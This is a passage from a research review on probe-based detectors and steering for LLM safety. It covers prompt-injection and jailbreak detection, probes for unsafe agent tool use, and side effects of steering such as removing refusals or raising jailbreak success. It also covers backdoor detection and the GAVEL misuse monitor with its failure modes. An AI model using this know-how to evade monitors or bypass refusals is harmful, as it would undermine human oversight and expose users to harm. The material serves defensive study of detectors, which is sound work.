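A probe can also rely on patterns created by the way researchers set up an experiment. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies detectors for prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. The usual tests compare the moment when the agent reads an injection with other moments in the same conversation, which differ in many ways besides the injection.

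A classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, with no words or activations as input. The researchers then ran the same tasks without the injection and compared the same moments in both versions. Probes trained in the usual way flagged 41% to 80% of the injection-free cases, depending on the model. They also flagged 92% to 98% of harmless notices formatted like injections.

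Adding such matched examples to the training data, labelled as harmless, removed the shortcut and cut the two ranges to 4–27% and 3–16%. In applications absent from the training data, the new probes still raised few false alarms, but they flagged only 58% of injections written as plain text, compared with 95% for the old probes.

Luo and colleagues encoded the harmful prompts so that they looked like scrambled text and left the harmless ones alone. The detector's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, but a simple statistic on the distribution of characters reached 0.997 or more. When the researchers encoded the harmless prompts too, the detector's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which showed that it had been detecting scrambled text. By contrast, a probe trained on plain text did work on the fine-tuned model of He and colleagues, which had learned to read its ciphers.

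Even researchers who look for such shortcuts can miss them at first. In the early experiments of Li and colleagues, item numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels, and the same requests appeared in both training and test data. They later repeated part of the work with constant item numbers and different requests in training and test data. In another experiment, on changes of conversational persona, the length of Llama's response predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for their internal score. Comparing a detector with simple predictors such as length, position or word counts takes little effort and can reveal a problem that a larger test set from the same source would not.

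### Evidence before the last token

A harmful request can also appear in the middle of a long prompt, where a probe on the last token may miss it. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested this with the harmful-request probe from SafeSwitch and similar probes for two other models. The training data contained only plain harmful and harmless prompts. For the test, Doda placed held-out harmful requests inside jailbreak text, such as a role-play.

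The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests but only 64% to 87% of the same requests in jailbreak text. Widening the probe's first layer from 64 to 1,024 units barely changed detection for two models and lowered it for the third.

Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens, and could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts across the three models. In all 279, the probe gave a high score somewhere within the request, but the score had dropped by the end of the prompt.

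This finding is weaker than it sounds, because single tokens often score high in harmless text too. Using each prompt's highest token score flagged every jailbreak prompt, but also every harmless XSTest prompt. With Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 on XSTest, while the last token's score averaged 0.229.

A better test is whether the sequence of activations as a whole separates the two classes. Doda reduced each activation to 64 numbers and fitted two statistical models of how these numbers change through a text, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. The score compares how well the two models fit a new prompt:

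s = (1/T) × [log p_harmful(z_1, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z_1, …, z_T)]

Here z_1 to z_T are the reduced activations for the T tokens of the user's text. If the logarithms for a 20-token prompt are −900 under the harmful model and −960 under the harmless one, the score is 60/20 = 3. Dividing by T keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. The threshold came from the plain training prompts.

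| Model | Jailbreak prompts caught, last token | Jailbreak prompts caught, sequence | XSTest flagged, last token | XSTest flagged, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence score did better on both measures without any jailbreak prompts in its training data. However, every prompt with jailbreak text contained a harmful request, so the score may partly respond to the role-play or the unusual length. Putting harmless requests in the same jailbreak text would have tested this. Wu and Wei put the harmful and harmless requests of each pair in the same jailbreak text, and Luo and colleagues also use harmless requests in jailbreak text.

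### Harmful requests and harmful responses

A detector that recognises harmful requests can still be poor at predicting which of them will get a harmful answer. Luo and colleagues examined this with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each written both plainly and with jailbreak text. They generated responses with Llama-3.1-8B and used Llama Guard 3 to judge them.

With jailbreak text, harmful requests got a harmful answer 27% of the time, up from 5%, and the detector's AUROC for telling harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the 100 harmful requests with jailbreak text, its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was 0.220, so successful attacks usually scored lower than failed ones.

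Most of the filter's correct flags were on requests that Llama was going to refuse anyway. At a threshold that flagged about 6% of harmless requests, the filter stopped 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed without it, but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. It still prevented more harm than blocking the same share of requests at random would have.

The reversal may occur because a model tends to refuse when its activations show strong signs of harm, so that among harmful requests a high score predicts a refusal. Luo and colleagues hypothesize a slightly different cause, that jailbreak text weakens the features the score uses and separately changes whether the model complies. Either explanation would fit Han and colleagues' earlier finding that their probes did worst on the kinds of harm where the model complied most.

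The reversal did not appear with Mistral, which answered 70% of the harmful requests with jailbreak text. The AUROC there was 0.491, about the same as guessing. Across 23 combinations of detectors, models, attacks and judges, 12 were clearly below chance and none was clearly above it, but the combinations share many of the same requests, so the results aren't independent. The labels are also uncertain, because a second judge, based on Qwen3, counted only 14 of the 27 successes. The AUROC under its labels was also 0.220.

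A probe can learn to predict the response if its labels record the response. Luo and colleagues used the same internal measurements to train a classifier on the outcomes. Its AUROC was 0.930 on new requests and 0.875 on types of jailbreak text it hadn't seen. On WildJailbreak it fell to 0.725, compared with 0.651 for the best word-based classifier.

Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with an ordinary linear probe on the last token of the prompt. They counted a request as leading to an unsafe response if at least three of four judge models classified the response as unsafe. The earlier example of a refused request for a violent depiction comes from this experiment.

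| Model | Unsafe responses, out of 1,000 | AUROC, all requests | AUROC, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.938 | 0.898 |

The last column is more informative because it covers only the 500 harmful requests. A probe that only detected harmful requests could do well on the whole set, since most unsafe responses follow such requests, but it could not separate one harmful request from another. The 0.973 for Llama therefore means that the probe could predict which harmful requests the model would answer. It may rely partly on topic, if Llama reliably refuses some subjects and answers others, but its predictions would still be useful for this model.

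The result for Llama is the best of the four, and all four are for new requests from a familiar source. Li and colleagues used outside data only to test the detection of harmful requests, so the 0.725 on WildJailbreak is the closest thing here to a figure for predicting responses to unfamiliar prompts. People who deliberately attack a detector can also defeat it, even if it does well in every test of this kind.

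## Tests of whether one property's signal serves another

A probe for harmful requests can be poor at predicting harmful responses, although both concern the same kind of harm. It would have to generalise much further to detect toxic text or a leaked phone number. The complaint that each existing method serves only one property combines three claims: that researchers test each method on a single property, that a detector for one property misses the others, and that steering against one property changes the others. Each claim can be true without the rest. For example, a toxicity probe that nobody has tested on leaked data might still detect leaks.

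In the simplest linear account, if the directions for two properties, w and v, overlap, each detector picks up some of the other property, but steering along one direction also shifts both. Steering along v changes a probe's value from w · h to w · h + α(w · v). If w and v are orthogonal (w · v = 0), steering along v does not change w's score, but a detector based on v does not pick up what w measures. This account is less accurate for real models, because later layers can turn a change along one direction into changes along others.

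### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

The most careful comparison of two kinds of risk is *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026). It studies trajectories, which are records of AI agents carrying out tasks by calling tools such as an email program or a payment service. The paper distinguishes harmful content, which is visible in a request or an answer, from unsafe tool use, where an action is harmful only in its context. For example, if a user asks an agent to check an invoice and the agent pays it, no single message looks harmful.

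Real trajectories can involve both risks, so the researchers assembled pairs that isolate one at a time. In the 180 pairs for unsafe tool use, all the messages and the final action are identical, and only the description of the tool the agent calls differs. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter for the user. The safe version of the login tool has parameters named "username" and "password", each with an explanation. In the unsafe version they are named "u" and "p", with no explanation, so nothing indicates which one takes the password. In the 258 pairs for harmful content, the scenario and tools are the same but the agent behaves differently. For example, when a user asks how to modify a commercial drone for aggressive use, the agent refuses in one version and explains how to do it in the other.

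For each risk, the researchers subtracted the average last-token activation of the safe trajectories from that of the unsafe ones. They then measured how often the unsafe trajectory in a held-out pair scored higher along the resulting direction. For tool use, the direction ranked up to 98% of pairs correctly in general-purpose models and up to 94% in three guard models, whose own outputs did no better than guessing on these pairs. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the direction in Qwen3-4B ranked the edited version higher only 54% of the time, so it doesn't simply detect badly documented tools. Harmful content was harder to rank, and the best result was 73%, in Qwen3-4B.

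In both general-purpose models, Qwen and Llama, the cosine similarity between the two directions was near zero through most layers. A direction computed from noisy data is also nearly orthogonal to other directions, so Jiao and Anderson split the pairs for each risk in half and computed a direction from each half. The similarity between halves reached 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. The directions are therefore fairly stable, and the near-zero similarity reflects a real difference between the two sets of pairs.

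Each direction also ranked the other risk's pairs less accurately than its own in all three guard models. The two sets of pairs come from different benchmarks, which could explain part of the drop, so the researchers ran a follow-up within one benchmark, ATBench. It used 250 trajectories with unsafe tool use, 69 with harmful content and 503 safe ones. The researchers removed the direction that separates all unsafe trajectories from the safe ones, then fitted a detector for each risk. The detectors had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own risk and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

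The procedure nearly guarantees the scores below 0.5. Suppose the average difference from safe trajectories is (1, 3) for one risk and (3, 1) for the other, with equally many examples of each. The cosine between these is 0.6, so either direction would partly detect the other risk. Their shared direction is the average, (2, 2), and removing it leaves exact opposites, (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The same happens with any two groups if the shared direction is a difference of averages, like the directions in the main experiment. The follow-up therefore confirms that the two groups differ, but not that an ordinary detector for one would miss the other.

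### One classifier for two kinds of risk

Orthogonal directions don't prevent a single classifier from covering both risks. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the first of which rises with harmful content and the second with unsafe tool use. The table gives w · h for three choices of weights:

| Trajectory | Activation | w = (1, 0) | w = (0, 1) | w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
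| Harmful content | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Unsafe tool use | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Safe, but slightly unusual in both ways | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The content detector, w = (1, 0), gives unsafe tool use the same score as a safe trajectory, so it can't detect unsafe tool use at any threshold. A single classifier with w = (1, 1) and a threshold of 1.5 detects both risks, but it also falsely flags the last trajectory, which neither separate detector would flag at that threshold. Training can find weights like (1, 1) only if the training data include both risks.

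Jiao and Anderson built such a classifier, TACIT, and trained it on six collections of labelled trajectories. Its simplest version is one linear probe on a middle layer. The refined version selects informative numbers from many layers, much as SIREN does (both researchers also worked on it), and averages several classifiers. The scores below are the average F1 for the safe and unsafe classes. The first column covers test trajectories from collections that TACIT trained on, and the second covers collections it did not train on. AgentDoG, the best of the three guard models, is a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned to judge agents, and the researchers used it as released.

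| System | Familiar collections | Collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT on Qwen3-4B, one linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT on Qwen3-4B, refined | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| TACIT on Llama-3.1-8B, one linear probe | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| TACIT on Llama-3.1-8B, refined | 85.4 | 63.5 |

The large lead on familiar collections comes mostly from the training data. Qwen3-4B itself scored 84.2 when fine-tuned on the same trajectories to write "safe" or "unsafe". The lead on unfamiliar collections is small, and a few labels might close it. Using labelled examples from each collection to choose a better threshold for AgentDoG raised its score on the familiar test trajectories from 62.3 to 65.5. When TraceSafe, the source of the tool-description pairs, was left out of training, the refined Qwen version scored 48.3 on it, about what random guessing would give. The detector evidently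 didn't learn to recognise TraceSafe's hazards from the other five collections.

The probe seems to use separate signals for the two risks. On the matched pairs, 23 of the activation's 2,560 numbers accounted for half of the probe's response to unsafe tool use but only 11% of its response to harmful content. Another set of 16 numbers accounted for half of the probe's response to harmful content and 1% of its response to unsafe tool use.

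These results provide little evidence about privacy on its own. Jiao and Anderson count leaks as unsafe tool use, and 270 of TraceSafe's unsafe trajectories involve leaks of user information, access keys or other data, but the matched pairs contain only edited tool descriptions. Nobody reran the agents after the edits, so "unsafe" in those pairs means that a hazard exists, not that an agent leaked data.

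### A shared direction for many harmful topics

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about harmful requests. They trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 topics, including racial hate, data theft and weapons, on the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's attention blocks. They then asked how many independent directions the 55 lists of weights contain. If singular value decomposition gives each direction a size s, the effective number is the smallest K for which

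(s_1² + … + s_K²) / (s_1² + … + s_55²) ≥ 0.95

In every layer except the second-to-last, K was 1, meaning that a single direction accounts for at least 95% of the probes' weights by this measure.

This result is less surprising given the training data, which had only ten prompts per topic and used the same ten everyday instructions as the safe examples for all 55 probes. Every probe could therefore learn largely the same thing, how a harmful question differs from those ten instructions. If the part common to all the probes has length 5 and the part specific to each topic has length 1, the common part accounts for about 25/26, or 96%, of the total squared length, and K would be 1 even though every topic had its own direction.

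Other results in the study support this reading. On ordinary text, the weapons probe and the data-theft probe shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". When the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, the new ones were also highly accurate, so one direction doesn't contain all the information about harm.

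The shared direction is still useful to someone who only wants to stop harmful requests, because it covers both racial hate and data theft. Steering against it cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. But all 55 topics are kinds of harmful request. A request for a racist speech is not toxic text, and a request for help stealing data is not a leak, so the shared direction is consistent with the separate ones that Jiao and Anderson found.

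### Side effects of steering

The broadest test of steering across properties is the work of Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with three aims: to remove refusals, to reduce false statements and to reduce social bias. After each intervention, they measured the model on 18 datasets covering nine areas, such as flattery, moral judgement, political views and reasoning. If y is a score from 0 to 1 before steering and y′ is the score afterwards, the two main measures are

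effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all the other datasets)

An intervention that raises its target score from 0.6 to 0.8 has an effectiveness of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If it changes four other scores by 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0, its entanglement is √(0.02/4), or about 0.07. Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement in another score counts as much as an equal decline. High entanglement therefore means that steering is unpredictable, but not necessarily harmful.

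Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviour, such as flattering the user and prolonging conversations, and moral and political judgements changed most. Their entanglement exceeded 10% with Llama and was about 5% with the other two models. Individual effects could be much larger. Removing refusals lowered moral judgement scores by up to 26%, and steering against false statements moved one model's political answers 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left.

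The ToxiGen dataset tests whether a model agrees with toxic statements about demographic groups. Removing refusals made Llama agree far more often but had a negligible effect on Qwen, so losing refusals doesn't always increase toxicity. Steering meant only to keep Llama's answers faithful to a supplied text also partly jailbroke it and made it much more likely to agree with toxic statements. However, agreeing with a toxic statement is different from writing one, and none of the nine areas is privacy.

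Siu and colleagues compared three ways of limiting side effects. The standard setting rejects interventions that change the model's predictions on everyday instructions too much. Without that filter, steering for refusals and false statements was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. The conditional setting also drops the filter, but steers only when a trigger like that of Lee, Padhi and colleagues fires. For refusals, this kept the gain in effectiveness, and entanglement stayed close to its level in the standard setting. For false statements, the conditional setting was usually the most effective, with slightly more entanglement. It did poorly on bias because the prompts in the bias tests resemble everyday instructions and the trigger fired when it shouldn't have.

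The refusal experiments all weaken safety by reducing refusals. Siu and colleagues did not steer towards more refusal, because earlier work had found that this makes models refuse everything and because the unsteered models already answered fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts. Increasing refusals may not have the opposite side effects to those measured when reducing them.

### Steering vectors and refusals

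Steering for an apparently unrelated trait can also affect whether a model helps with harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested steering vectors for traits such as flattery, openness and self-awareness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait and model, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. Without jailbreak wording, the changes were usually below 15%.

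A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it affected jailbreaks. For example, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made jailbreaks less successful. The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction was a better predictor. In five of the six models, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how strongly each vector affected one type of jailbreak, but in the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it accounted for almost none.

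The overlap predicts the effect very well but explains a minor part of it. When Li and colleagues removed the overlap from each steering vector, the average change in jailbreak success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed component. In either case, making a steering vector orthogonal to one known direction at one layer is not enough to prevent side effects.

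Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead learned which direction to remove. Their method searches for a direction r that, once subtracted from the steering vector, keeps the model as likely to refuse harmful requests as it was without steering. The search is constrained to keep the steered text close to what the original vector produced and to avoid increasing refusals of harmless requests. After each step, the method gives more weight to constraints that the current solution violates and less to those it satisfies. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three steered traits and seven attack scenarios, three of which use attacks that were absent from training.

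| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The new vectors mostly preserved the intended effect, averaging 105% of its original size for Qwen2.5-7B, 88% for Qwen2.5-14B and 113% for Llama. Steering raised the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless but alarming requests by at most 3.2 percentage points.

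Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm steering does to safety can be separated from its benefit. That seems right for the traits they tested, but it depends on the constraints. When they removed both constraints in a test with Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended effect disappeared. Removing two directions instead of one cut jailbreak success a little further but more than halved the intended effect. The method also protects only what its training objective includes. A developer who wants to steer without increasing leaks or toxic replies would therefore need examples and a constraint for each.

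For Qwen2.5-7B, the cleaned vectors lowered the success of most attacks whether the researchers added or subtracted them. Overlap with a single refusal direction can't explain this, because reversing the vector would then reverse its effect. Any large enough disturbance may disrupt a carefully worded jailbreak, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to the direction removed.

Side effects can also be beneficial. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added a steering vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning a model on data that display the trait, then removed it. Supplying the trait through the vector is meant to reduce how much of it the model learns. With a vector for making things up, the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B, but the trait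 itself stayed at 70% or above in every model. The fine-tuning data had probably damaged the models' refusals, and the vector may mainly have limited that damage.

The effects of a vector for flattery were smaller and depended on the test. In Qwen2.5-14B, success on HarmBench stayed at 48%, but compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise, but a developer who checked only HarmBench would have seen no change.

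### Evidence for shared causes

If two failures have the same internal cause, one remedy should help with both. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, argue that this is so for false statements and jailbreaks, using LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two models that process images as well as text. They define a loss for each failure. The jailbreak loss is low when the model is likely to write a chosen harmful answer. The loss for false statements depends on how attention is distributed:

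loss = −log A_t + λ Σ log A_j

Here A_t is the attention that an output token pays to a chosen position t, and the sum covers all the other positions.

The mathematical argument is inconsistent because the proof that the two losses approach the same value assumes that λ goes to zero, whereas the argument that their gradients align requires a large λ. The loss also measures attention to an arbitrary position, not whether a statement is false.

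The researchers tested these losses on 50 common-sense questions with the models' image input switched off. Both losses fell over 80 optimisation steps, as losses normally do when a procedure minimises them. More strikingly, their gradients had a cosine similarity above 0.93, but the researchers compared them only with each other. If the gradient for an ordinary harmless answer were just as similar, the result would reflect how these models respond to optimisation in general.

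The tests of defences are better evidence. FigStep, an attack that puts the harmful instruction into an image, succeeded against LLaVA-1.5 in 82% of cases. Two methods designed to reduce false statements cut this to 35% and 31%, about as much as two jailbreak defences did (36% and 28%). The jailbreak defences also raised the share of correct answers on a test of visual illusions and misleading images from 20% to 32% and 30%, while the methods for false statements raised it to 43% and 36%. Jin and colleagues found similar results with MiniGPT-4 and with a second attack.

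A defence can help with both failures even if they share no specific cause, for example by making the model more cautious or changing how it reads images. Counting how many harmless requests the defended models still answered would help distinguish these explanations. The experiments don't use a detector on activations, so they can't show that a probe for false statements would catch jailbreaks. But they do give good reason not to assume that every failure needs its own remedy.

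*The Tug of War Within* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence of shared structure for privacy. The researchers measured how often four models responded appropriately to requests that invade someone's privacy and to requests for unfair content about social groups. Fine-tuning the models to handle privacy better made them handle fairness worse, and adding fairness examples to the training data didn't solve the problem. The researchers then scored every weight by how much the loss would change without it, once on privacy examples and once on fairness examples. They set the weights that scored high on both to zero, except those that matter for general ability.

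Fairness and privacy both improved in all four models. In Qwen2-7B, appropriate responses rose from 67% to 75% for fairness and from 74% to 84% for privacy, while fine-tuning on both kinds of data gave 54% and 79%. Oddly, the models handled privacy better without the weights that seem to matter most for it, possibly because the edit makes a model more cautious in general. Qian and colleagues found that the edited model used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often. Their tests of general ability, which include multiple-choice questions and text classification, wouldn't detect a rise in refusals of harmless requests.

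### Pairs of properties that researchers have tested

Leaving aside detectors built for several properties at once, the evidence on harmful help, toxicity and privacy leakage is uneven:

| Pair | Using one property's detector on the other | Steering one and measuring the other |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help and privacy leakage | Tested in one privacy setting, with poor results | Apparently untested |
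| Harmful help and toxicity | Tested only indirectly, with harmful requests on many topics | Tested with agreement with toxic statements, with different results by model |
| Toxicity and privacy leakage | Apparently untested | Tested only indirectly, with requests about fairness and privacy |

The poor result for privacy comes from Das and Fioretto, who tested their jailbreak probe on attempts to obtain data. Nobody seems to have tested whether a harmfulness or toxicity probe responds when a model actually recites a real phone number from its training data.

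For these three properties, researchers therefore do mostly test each method on only one property. The claim that detectors don't transfer is well supported for some pairs of risks, but not for toxicity and leakage. Side effects of steering are well documented, although mostly for refusals, false statements and social traits.

A direct test would need little new data. Researchers could train separate probes for toxic replies, leaked personal data and harmful help on the same model, with matched harmless examples for each, and run every probe on all three test sets. Comparing how well each probe ranks harmful examples above harmless ones with its results at a fixed threshold would show whether a probe that fails on another property must be replaced or only needs a new threshold. Steering the same model along each probe's direction and measuring all three kinds of output, as well as refusals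 of harmless requests, would test for side effects.

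## Detectors built to cover several properties

Since 2024, some researchers have used the same procedure to train a separate detector for each of several properties, while others have built a single detector that flags them all. The early studies trained separate detectors.

### One procedure, separate detectors

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed a 7-billion-parameter model for five properties: truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, social stereotypes and robustness to typing errors. They used 360 versions of the model that the LLM360 project had saved during its training. Each property had its own dataset, with the toxicity data coming from ToxiGen and the privacy data from ConfAIde.

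The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each property at each of 32 layers in each saved version of the model, or 11,520 probes per property. They tested each one on held-out sentences from its own dataset. Accuracy rose early in the model's training and was highest in the middle layers. Linear probes can therefore read all five properties from one model, but each of these probes covers only one property.

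Qian and colleagues also steered the finished chat model, AmberChat, towards truthfulness and measured the other properties. They tried two steering vectors, one from a version saved halfway through training and one from AmberChat itself.

| Measure | No steering | Halfway vector | AmberChat's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | 39.3% | 73.2% | 69.8% |
| Toxic outputs | 9.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
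| Correct privacy judgements | 50.6% | 61.8% | 51.9% |
| Correct answers about stereotypes | 53.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Both vectors reduced toxicity, but only one clearly improved the privacy score. That score is the percentage of correct choices between two answers, so guessing would give about 50%. It doesn't measure how often the model reveals private information.

Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *LLMScan*, object that existing methods usually target a single kind of misbehaviour, so a developer needs several systems. Their own method makes many small changes to a model's computation and records the effects:

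1. Replace each token of the prompt in turn with a dash, and measure how far the attention scores in a few selected heads move. Summarise these distances with five statistics, such as their mean and range.
2. Skip each layer in turn, and measure the change in the model's score for the first token of its answer.
3. Give all the results to a small neural network. For a model with 32 layers, this is a list of 37 numbers.

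A 100-token prompt needs 132 altered runs of such a model, whereas an ordinary probe reuses the normal run. The detectors had an average AUROC above 0.98 on lies, jailbreaks, toxic responses and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The lies came from models told to lie, so a detector could have picked up traces of that instruction. None of the four tasks concerned privacy.

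Zhang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each kind of misbehaviour, although they describe their approach as unified. A developer who wants to detect all four kinds has to collect four sets of labelled examples and maintain four detectors.

### Elements and rules in GAVEL

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, detect smaller components that can appear in many kinds of misuse, and combine them with logical rules. They call these components "cognitive elements" and use 23 of them:

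| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the user | Buy, click, download, go somewhere, grant access, provide information, send something |
| Tasks | Create content, build trust, write database queries |
| Behaviour | Engage emotionally, threaten, spread hate speech, pose as a human, flatter, endorse conspiracies |
| Topics | Taxation, faulty database queries, electoral politics, personal information, payment tools, LGBTQ+ people, ethnic identity |

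To train the detector, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 300 short examples of each element. They then told the monitored model to think about the element while revising each example, and recorded its activations as it wrote. The resulting detector worked better than one trained on activations recorded while the model only read the examples.

The recorded activations are the outputs of the attention blocks in a range of layers (13 to 26 in Mistral-7B), which together give about 57,000 numbers per token. A small recurrent network processes these activations in order, five tokens at a time, and estimates a separate probability for each element. Several elements can be present at once, although every training example illustrates only one.

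Each element has its own threshold. Once its probability passes the threshold, the system marks the element as present, usually for the rest of the conversation. It then checks every rule against the list of elements present.

### A rule about personal information

One rule targets scams in which a model poses as a shop's customer service and asks for personal details:

flag if personal information AND payment tools AND (buy OR click OR download OR go somewhere OR grant access OR provide information OR send something)

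In this invented conversation, all thresholds are 0.5 and the table shows the highest probability in each passage:

| What the assistant writes | Personal information | Payment tools | Provide information | Elements present so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the customer's full name and address | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.85 | Personal information, provide information |
| Apologises for a late parcel | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | The same two |
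| Offers a refund by gift card | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.20 | All three |

The rule fires at the third passage, although no single passage contains all three elements. A reviewer can see which elements caused the flag and where they appeared. But an honest shop assistant who asks for an address and then offers a refund by gift card would also trigger the rule, because it doesn't test whether the assistant is lying about its identity or whether the shop has a right to the data.

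Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a graded score for rules that require several elements. For three elements with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, it is their geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)^(1/3)

The highest values in the example give a score of (0.92 × 0.88 × 0.85)^(1/3), or about 0.88. If the probability of payment tools had been only 0.05, the score would have been 0.34, whereas an ordinary average would have been 0.61. A missing element therefore lowers the score sharply. An operator can also adjust the threshold for the whole rule.

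### Tests and errors

The researchers tested nine rules, covering phishing, database attacks, delusional thinking, hateful content, election propaganda and three kinds of scam. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations with misuse, 50 of them reserved for setting thresholds, and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. The main comparison was with a classifier trained on activations from whole misuse conversations, using the nine categories as labels. These are the averages for Mistral-7B:

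| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Related harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 96% | Under 1% |
| Classifier for misuse categories | 0.97 | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 93% | 3% |

The largest gap in false alarms was on phishing, where the category classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations and GAVEL flagged almost none. However, the category classifier was trained on 9,000 malicious dialogues and no harmless ones. Training on matched harmless examples greatly improved other probes, so this comparison doesn't show that elements work better than a well-trained detector for each category.

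The category classifier did better than GAVEL on ordinary conversations. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of those from UltraChat, a collection of instruction-style dialogues, and 0.8% of those from DialogueSum, which contains everyday conversations. The classifier flagged 3% and 0%. The phishing rule may explain some of GAVEL's false alarms, because it requires only that the model create content and either mention personal information or tell someone to click or provide something. A newsletter that invites readers to click a link satisfies it. The election rule flags any content the model creates about electoral politics, which could include a school essay.

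The results for the shop-scam rule are also inconsistent. Three tables in the paper give its false-positive rate as 0%, 4% and 14%, while the share of scams caught stays close to 90%. For a shop with 1,000 honest support conversations a day, these rates would mean 0, 40 or 140 false alarms a day.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also used a tool based on language models to write elements and rules for outside datasets without human help. The rules caught 76% of phishing cases, 97% of political-risk cases, and 91% and 98% of two kinds of hateful text. The researchers reported only the share caught in these tests, so it's unclear whether the rules also flagged too much harmless text.

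GAVEL seems hard to defeat by adding distracting text. When attackers mixed harmful material with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught 1% of the shop scams and GAVEL caught 89%. One reason may be that an element stays on GAVEL's list however much harmless text follows it. Keeping elements on the list could also increase false alarms in long conversations, where unrelated passages can supply the elements of a rule one by one.

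The detector adds about 0.2 milliseconds to the 32 milliseconds Mistral-7B takes per token. The example texts and rules also worked with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but each model needs its own recorded activations and trained network. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reported in July that the developers were presenting GAVEL at the Black Hat security conference and that it was still a research project. The developers hope organisations will share rules, as they already share rules for detecting malicious software.

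### Neurons as detectors without labels

GAVEL still needs example texts for each new element. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Jasmine Shone of Anthropic's Fellows programme and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic tried to avoid this by using single feed-forward neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chooses the neurons without labelled training examples, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and a tool that interprets the vectors they add.

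These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. The approach is attractive for covering many properties because a developer needs only a description of a property to start looking for its detector. Setting a threshold and measuring false alarms would still require labelled cases, though fewer than training does.

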